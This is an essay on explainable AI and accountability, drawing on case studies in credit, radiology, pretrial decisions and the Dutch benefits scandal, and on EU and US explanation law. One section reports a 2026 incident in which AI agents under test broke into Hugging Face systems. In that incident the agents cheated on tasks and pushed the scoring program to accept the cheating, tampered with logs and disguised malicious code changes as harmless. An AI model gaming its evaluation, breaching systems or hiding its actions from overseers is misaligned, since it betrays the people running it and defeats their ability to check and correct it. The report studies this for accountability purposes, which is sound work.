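Financial firms audit every model internally, and data scientists told Bhatt and colleagues that they hoped explanations would help with these audits. The auditors check whether the model's logic is sound, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and monitor it afterwards. They also want to see how small changes to the inputs affect the output. For example, they would suspect that a model was unstable if an extra €100 of debt cut an applicant's estimate from 0.61 to 0.40.

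The audit lets risk and legal teams question the people who built the model, but the applicant has no part in it. Some organisations required even less. One scientist said that senior managers had strongly promoted explainability, and that in some places it had become a formality.

Organisations often judged explanations by whether they matched experts' intuition, which has the same weakness as judging them by plausibility. The credit organisation preferred SHAP to LIME partly because LIME's explanations were often surprising. LIME's results can vary with how it samples nearby cases, so this preference may have been sensible.

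A hospital may ask for accuracy rather than explanations when it uses AI. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied a large US teaching hospital that used AI tools to help diagnose lung and breast cancer and to estimate children's bone age. All three tools had good published results, but none explained its outputs. A leader of AI research at the hospital said that a tool needs no explaining if it performs well. Technology existed to show which parts of an X-ray had most influenced the bone-age tool's result, but the hospital had not installed it.

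Institutional acceptance was a poor guide to use. Radiologists in all three departments opened the AI's results, but in two departments the results hardly ever changed a diagnosis. Counting clicks would therefore have overstated use of the tools.

### How professionals treat results they must answer for

Lebovitz and colleagues observed 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours over ten months, recorded over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. The radiologists made their own judgement before looking at the AI's result, which usually differed. They couldn't see why, and became less certain as a result. One asked how anyone could trust the machine that much when the doctor is still responsible.

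The lung radiologists dealt with this by investigating any spot the tool circled that they had passed over. They enlarged it, followed it through neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and compared it with older scans. One radiologist found three unexpected circles, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. He never learned why the tool had marked those spots, but he could give his own reasons for each decision.

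The breast radiologists also saw marked locations, but they evaluated over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. They usually glanced at a mark and dismissed it. The bone-age radiologists had more time but little to investigate, because the tool gave only an age, such as 11 years and 8 months. Their reference book went up in steps of a year. One radiologist said she would have no answer if somebody asked her how she knew it was 11 years and 8 months.

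These differences suggest that a professional can answer for a decision without an explanation of the AI if she can check its output against other evidence and has time to do so. A hospital might therefore gain more from giving breast radiologists five minutes per patient than from buying them heat maps, which would also take time to read. This is a hypothesis, because the departments differed in diseases, images, tools and workloads at once. Lebovitz and colleagues also lacked the long-term health records to tell whether the lung radiologists' extra work led to better diagnoses.

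In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues asked eight sitting judges from two US states to think aloud while deciding whether to release fictional defendants before trial. All eight worked in districts that used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant's risk from nine facts such as age and missed court dates. Each judge saw a recommendation and made a decision, then saw counterfactual explanations and could revise the decision.

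At first, the judges mistook the counterfactuals for facts about the defendant. One judge read that the recommendation would have been milder if the defendant had missed one court date instead of two, and thought he had now missed only one. Others couldn't understand how the same defendant could have changed in ways that made him both more and less risky. After the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored the counterfactuals because they had to decide about the actual person. Four of the judges had received extra training and could mostly explain what a counterfactual was, but they behaved the same way.

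The judges read the counterfactual as information about the defendant, although it was meant to inform them about the model. Yacoby and colleagues attribute this misreading to legal training. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but they don't ask what they would do with a defendant who had a different past.

Researchers who recorded only decisions could easily have misinterpreted the results. If judges had become more lenient after misreading a counterfactual, the researchers might have credited the explanation with an effect. If the misreadings had cancelled out, they might have concluded that judges understood the explanations and found them useless. Listening to the judges revealed the misreading and showed that it could be dangerous, because a judge might detain somebody over a conviction that never existed.

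One judge suggested a use for counterfactuals. If one showed that an old missed court date had strongly affected the recommendation, he might ask about it at the hearing and give it less weight if the defendant had since turned his life around. That would help a defendant contest the recommendation. It also suggests that the explanation might be more useful to a defence lawyer, who is looking for grounds to dispute the recommendation, than to the judge.

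The judges volunteered or were referred by other participants, worked through about four cases each in an hour, and knew the defendants weren't real. They may have understated how much they rely on the scores. Several said they paid the scores little attention, then described following the recommendation. One believed that judges had been asked to defer to it. One of the researchers, who had attended the training, said the instructors had told judges only that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it. Written policy left the decision to the judge, so an auditor who read only the policy would not discover that this judge believed otherwise.

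### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many to repay years of childcare benefits. A parliamentary committee published its findings in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), and the government resigned in January 2021. From 2013, the authority had used a self-learning model to select risky applications for checking, so people often cite the scandal as a failure of AI. One of the model's inputs was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials had to review high-scoring applications but were not told why the scores were high.

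Much of the harm came after the selection. The authority read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid €500 of her own share might have to repay the full €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. Parents often could not find out which document was missing or what they had done wrong. Some obtained their files, but officials had blacked out much of the text.

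Different people therefore needed different explanations:

| Who | What they needed to know | Would explaining the model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Official checking an application | Why the score was high | Yes, if the official was free to disregard a bad reason |
| Parent | Which payment or document was in dispute | No, this was in the authority's files |
| Appeal judge | Whether full repayment was a fair response to a small error | No, this depended on the law |
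| Minister or member of parliament | How many families the policy was ruining | Hardly, this required records of outcomes and complaints |

Even the use of nationality could have been discovered without an explanation tool. The designers had put it into the model, so a published list of inputs would have revealed it. An attribution could have shown an official how much nationality mattered in a particular case, and some officials might then have objected.

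Some families got into trouble for reasons other than a high score. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose benefits the authority had stopped because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud. Officials decided this for the whole group without first establishing what each family had done.

The committee blamed the authority and ministers, but also parliament for passing such a rigid law and the courts for upholding it. A perfect explanation of every risk score might have reduced discrimination in who came under suspicion, an important benefit. But parents who did come under suspicion would still have faced the same demands under the repayment rule, and their appeals would have been just as hopeless.

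### When the organisation that must explain lacks the evidence

The Dutch authority withheld information that it had, but other organisations may not have the evidence at all. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot describes AI-assisted decisions as the product of a chain of models, data sources, software, business rules and people, often controlled by several companies. A bank may be legally accountable for a refusal even though its suppliers hold part of the evidence.

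Companies often record the inputs and outputs of an AI service, but they may not record the model version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved, the thresholds or any later adjustment of the result. Suppose a bank rents its model from a supplier and refuses an applicant in March because the model's estimate is 0.56, below the bank's threshold of 0.60. She appeals in June, the bank enters the same facts, and the estimate is now 0.61. If the supplier has updated the model without telling the bank, nobody at the bank can tell whether the March estimate was a mistake or the difference comes only from the update, and an explanation of the June model cannot establish why she was refused in March.

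The bank can avoid this by saving the details of each decision and by requiring access to old versions as a condition of purchase. Both have to happen before anyone complains, so an institution should ask for them before adoption, along with accuracy.

### Reconstructing an incident from records of reasoning

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself. The company that had to explain the incident held almost all the evidence, so outsiders depended on it for access.

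Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they studied transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, the text an agent writes for itself as it works.

The reasoning helped most with motive. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. But in a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents had found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* describes the reconstructed motive as a wish to understand how that program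 worked. Someone who saw only the break-in could easily have assumed the agents wanted to steal the answers.

The records also showed differences between the agents. One wrote that another agent's activity was malicious and that it should avoid it, and took no part. So at least one agent could recognise the problem from the information it had, which makes it harder to argue that the whole episode was an innocent misunderstanding of the task.

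Such records warrant caution. The investigators' first data were incomplete, and they returned to OpenAI twice. METR (2026) reports that they received a fuller set of transcripts the last time, on 15 and 16 August. The agents had also tried to tamper with logs, and by noze's account 7 per cent of the transcripts examined were spoofed. Even a complete and genuine transcript contains only what the agent wrote, which may not be what drove its behaviour. Investigators can compare the written reasons with the actions that followed, and a reason that predicts many later actions is more credible than one that appears once. In this case, the investigators could not rerun the main model to test their conclusions because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

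There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they used other AI models to analyse it, including one that had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious changes under a harmless description. The AI that summarised the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another AI, asked to check the summary, suggested that it might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents had approved it. Wijk and colleagues caught this by investigating the case themselves, but they could not do the same for every transcript.

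OpenAI also decided which dates counted as part of the incident and could redact the report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. When the reports appeared, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found matters that OpenAI had not disclosed.

The transcripts are evidence of what the agents did and perhaps why. They don't show who at OpenAI approved the test, judged the isolation adequate or ignored a warning, if anyone did. Answering those questions requires emails, approval records and interviews with staff. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI is the actor, and an agent's written motive is part of what OpenAI has to account for. The investigators could question OpenAI and publish a judgement, but they had no power to impose consequences, so they were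 at most part of a forum.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. OpenAI has said it will spend much more computing power on monitoring agents' reasoning so that it can intervene sooner. Records of that reasoning could also serve as evidence later, but they would lose much of their value if training rewarded agents for writing innocent-looking reasons.

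### The cases nobody investigates

Investigators usually study decisions that have already gone wrong. Because they know the outcome, they can easily take a missing explanation or an ignored warning for the cause. Suppose an inquiry examines 50 wrongful refusals at a bank and finds that 40 of the files contain no reasons. If the files for correct refusals lack reasons just as often, the inquiry has not shown that giving reasons would have prevented the errors, though the bank may still have failed in its duty to every applicant whose file lacks them.

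A bank could guard against this by having reviewers examine a random sample of ordinary decisions alongside the disputed ones, without knowing which are which. Before learning how each decision turned out, the reviewers would try to reconstruct it from the saved records and note what was missing. This would show the bank how many of its decisions it could explain if asked, though it wouldn't prove what caused the errors.

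## What courts and legislators require of an explanation

A bank that cannot reconstruct why it refused someone may be breaking the law. In the European Union, a person turned down by an automated system can demand an explanation. Judges assess that explanation mainly by whether it helps the person challenge the decision, which is the accountability criterion. EU law separately requires systems to be accurate, but a company cannot avoid explaining its decisions by showing that most of them are right.

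### A phone contract for €10 a month

The most important case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court as CK. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments, had automatically rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court claiming that trade secrecy protected everything else.

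CK won in October 2019, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, even though it had told her nothing new. She went back to the Vienna court, which appointed an expert. The expert said that CK needed at least the data used about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. So that she could check this, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had reason to want a check because the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal implied that she could not afford €10 a month.

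The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The CJEU reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision to effectively use their rights under Article 22(3) to contest it and express their point of view.

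This purpose is also why disclosing the algorithm is not enough. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The complexity of the system does not excuse a company from giving the applicant such an explanation.

The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The case of the misrecorded salary showed that a true counterfactual can leave an error in the file hidden. The opening words of Article 15(1) of the GDPR address that problem separately by giving people access to their data so that they can check it. CK was therefore entitled to both her data and an explanation.

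A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a law, because the interests have to be weighed in each case. Review by an authority or court is better than letting the company judge its own claim of secrecy, but the applicant may have to argue about a document she cannot read.

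Under the ruling, the company owed CK an explanation whether or not she would have paid her phone bill. A study of the score's accuracy therefore could not have shown that the company had met this duty.

The case is less encouraging as evidence that people can use this right. More than five years passed between CK's first victory and the CJEU's judgment, and few people would persist that long over €10 a month. Even after that judgment, the national court still has to decide the dispute, because the CJEU only interprets the law, as its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains.

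### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. Lenders often buy a score from another company, so either company could claim that the other made the decision. The CJEU addressed this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, groups people with others who have similar characteristics to predict whether they will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

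The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency would not have to explain a score if it had made no decision, and the bank generally lacks the information to explain it. The ruling also means that such scoring is prohibited unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

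Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the holding depends on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU gave no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications from people with poor scores, and one refuses 980 while the other refuses 600. The judgment clearly covers the first bank. The second could argue that its officers make the decisions, although the score may still have caused hundreds of refusals.

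A bank could try to avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign every refusal. That should not work if the officer sees the score and nearly always follows it, because the score would still determine the result. The argument that Article 22 does not apply is much stronger for Buijsman's design, in which an officer decides difficult applications without seeing the score, because the officer has her own reasons and can state them.

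### Three European rights

Two newer EU laws contain similar rights. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must write into national law, sets rules for consumer loans.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The person whose data the company processes | A person who considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights | The consumer whose creditworthiness the lender assesses |
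| Of whom | The company responsible for the processing, which can be a scoring agency | The organisation that uses the AI system | The lender |
| For which decisions | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Those based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with similar effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data |
| For what | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
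| Applies from | May 2018 | 2 August 2026, with the doubts below | 20 November 2026 |

The directive gives borrowers the broadest protection. It applies whenever automated processing was involved, even if an officer signed off on the decision. Under the GDPR, a refused applicant may first have to prove that a machine effectively made the decision.

Article 86 overlaps with the other two, but it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) concludes that it therefore does not apply to credit scoring, which the directive covers. Article 86 probably matters most where a person decides with an AI system's help and no other law gives a right to an explanation, such as when a manager rejects a job applicant after reading an AI ranking. The GDPR right might not help that applicant,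 because the decision was not solely automated.

Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date, although legislators changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. The amending regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the regulation neither amends nor postpones it.

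A claim made under Article 86 now may still fail, because the article covers only high-risk systems and the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk has been postponed. An employer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. A job applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

A second obstacle may last longer. The amended Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If this exemption covers Article 86, a private employer that installs a recruitment system in 2027 and never changes it might never have to give anyone this explanation. The text does not clearly settle either point.

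### Specific reasons in American law

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she may request them. The lender must name the principal reasons, such as late payments or high debts, and cannot simply say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. American credit law does not mention the logic of a machine, and the lender need not explain how or why those reasons counted against her.

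A feature attribution therefore suits the American duty fairly well, while a counterfactual is closer to what the CJEU suggested. The American duty applies to refusals by both people and machines, so there is no need to argue about which of them decided.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how this duty applies to complex models. In its view, a lender breaks the law if it cannot give specific reasons because its model is too complex. In the 2022 circular, the bureau added that lenders using post-hoc explanations must be able to validate that those explanations are accurate. It withdrew both circulars in May 2025. The statute did not change, so lenders must still give specific reasons, but the bureau no longer has a published position on how accurate a post-hoc explanation must be.

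Colorado's 2024 AI law would have covered decisions beyond credit, such as those about jobs and housing. An organisation that used AI in an unfavourable decision would have had to state the principal reasons for it and how far the system contributed. It would also have had to let the person correct wrong data and appeal. The state has since re-enacted the statute, so the 2024 text is no longer a reliable guide to what organisations there must do.

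### Explaining a model or justifying a decision

Górski argues that even a perfect technical explanation would give borrowers the wrong kind of information. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, or how somebody reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, or the reasons that support it. XAI methods describe the context of discovery. People expect a judge to justify her decision by setting out the facts, the law, and an argument that connects them, not to describe the mental process that led to it.

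Górski compares a bank that buys a credit score to a judge who hears an expert witness. Polish courts rarely depart from expert opinions, but a judge there cannot justify a verdict merely by saying that the expert decided. Górski thinks the bank should likewise have to present not just the score but also the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and a chain of reasoning that both the borrower and a supervisor can assess.

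Two invented letters to a refused loan applicant show the difference. One says that her debts lowered her estimate by 0.08. The other says, "Our lending rules allow repayments of up to 35 per cent of income. According to our records, yours would be 41 per cent." The second letter gives her much more to dispute, including the records, the arithmetic and whether the limit is reasonable.

The second letter could also be untrue. If the bank refused her because of a model's overall estimate, and an employee then looked for a respectable reason, the 35 per cent rule may have played no part. Somebody with access to the bank's files could check. If 300 earlier applicants exceeded the limit and the bank lent to 120 of them, the bank does not follow the rule it cites, or has left out its exceptions. Judges also reach conclusions by intuition and find reasons later, as Górski notes, but their reasons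 are public and an appeal court can test them against other cases. A borrower cannot make that comparison because she sees only her own letter.

Górski's standard therefore needs a second condition, that the bank actually applied the reasons it states. The CJEU's ruling, which he does not discuss, supplies this condition by requiring an account of the procedure "actually applied". He suggests that language models could write justifications from the case data and the output of explanation tools. He acknowledges that the models may invent facts, and proposes supporting them with logical rules. Those rules would have to ensure that the reasons match the decision as well as sound right.

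His evidence comes mainly from lawyers. They were unsure how to interpret text in which an XAI tool had highlighted the most important passages, and tax lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike the arguments they normally use. Borrowers may react differently, but the British credit trial by Belton and colleagues partly supports him, because participants who learned more about the algorithm's rule were worse at judging its decisions.

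It is unclear whether the law already requires justification. Under European guidelines that Górski cites, companies should explain why they consider the categories of data relevant, which goes beyond describing what a model did. He also reports that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require companies to justify automated decisions. The CJEU requires companies to describe their procedure and principles, but did not say they must defend them. A bank could satisfy that wording by stating clearly that it counts short employment against applicants, without saying why this is fair.

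The CJEU's judgment is clearer on whether an explanation can give only the weights that a system assigns to each factor across all cases. Courts in Amsterdam and Austria had accepted such explanations. General weights can mislead, because income might have half the total weight overall even though one applicant was refused because of her credit history. The judgment grants people an explanation of the result in their own case, which is hard to reconcile with general weights alone.

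### Individual complaints and tests of outcomes

BEUC, a federation of more than 40 European consumer organisations, also judges explanations by what people can do with them. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC asks the EU for guidelines on Article 86 that would link the right to an explanation with the right to complain. A consumer whose explanation suggested a violation could then complain to a market surveillance authority. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they think they owe no explanation. That last requirement would be a small burden and might have helped CK, who spent years disputing whether the company had already told her enough.

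BEUC argues that the CJEU's reading of the GDPR should also determine what Article 86 means, partly because the two provisions use the same wording. They share the word "meaningful", but Article 86 refers to the system's role and the main elements of the decision, not to the logic involved. The argument from purpose is better, because if people have a right to complain under the AI Act, they need enough information to use it.

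But BEUC expects too much of a single explanation when it hopes one could reveal that a system used biased data or that nobody validated it properly. An explanation of one refusal will rarely show either.

Someone who agrees with Krishnan that outcomes are enough to expose discrimination could therefore object that regulators would protect people better by testing systems directly. Suppose a lender refuses 24 per cent of 10,000 applicants from one ethnic group and 20 per cent of 10,000 from another, although the two groups are equally likely to repay. The difference of 400 refusals is far too large to be chance. Each refused applicant might receive a clear letter about debts and income, but none could see the pattern that a regulator would find in the lender's records.

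EU law partly reflects this argument. The GDPR's recitals call for appropriate statistical procedures that keep the risk of errors low and prevent discriminatory effects. A lender needs data on ethnicity to compare ethnic groups, and the GDPR protects such data especially strictly. The AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process this data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 Omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, if the processing is strictly necessary and the same safeguards apply.

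But outcome tests miss other errors. If clerks mistype 50 salaries across both groups, the refusal rates hardly change, and only those 50 applicants have the payslips that would prove the mistake. The objection shows that explanations are a poor way to find discrimination between groups, but not that testing can replace them.

### From the legal standard to a test

None of these laws specifies how to test an explanation method. The legal standard still implies questions that a researcher could put to one:

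| Question | How to test it | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Can people tell which of their data the system used? | Compare their answers with the system's records | Whether the explanation must also list data the system ignored |
| Does the explanation describe what the system actually did? | Change the model's reasons and see whether the explanation changes | How accurate an approximation must be |
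| Can people understand it? | Ask them to restate it and apply it to a new case | Whether the standard is an average reader or the particular applicant |
| Can people find and state grounds for a challenge? | Plant errors in some files and leave others correct | Whether a bad rule is a ground, or only bad data |
| Does it justify the rule? | Ask independent lawyers whether the reasons support the decision | Whether the law requires this at all |
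| Does it still work without the trade secrets? | Compare full and redacted versions | How much usefulness secrecy may cost |

The first question matters because the CJEU requires companies to say which personal data they used. Judging by the British trial, a company could do this and still omit the most useful part, the data that its algorithm ignored.

For the second question, a researcher could reuse the sound model and the flawed model from the test of warranted trust. An explanation method fails if it produces the same letter whether the applicant was refused because of her debts or because of her postcode, however clear the letter is.

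The third question raises a difficulty for any experiment because the right to an explanation belongs to each person, and the CJEU requires one that "the data subject" can understand. If 90 per cent of volunteers understand a letter, a researcher might call it a success, but an applicant among the other 10 per cent might still be entitled to a better explanation. A bank could offer a conversation with an employee to anyone who does not understand the letter, and the researcher should then test the letter and the conversation together.

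The experiment with planted errors would address the fourth question. There is also a legal reason to include files without errors. BEUC cites an earlier CJEU ruling that people need enough information to decide whether there is any point in going to court. An explanation can therefore also succeed by helping someone who has no case to realize that.

Answering the last question could give regulators a figure they currently lack. If volunteers found 30 of 40 planted errors with the full explanation and 12 with the version that protects the company's secrets, secrecy would deprive applicants of 18 valid challenges for every 40 errors. An authority would still have to decide whether protecting the trade secret justifies that loss.
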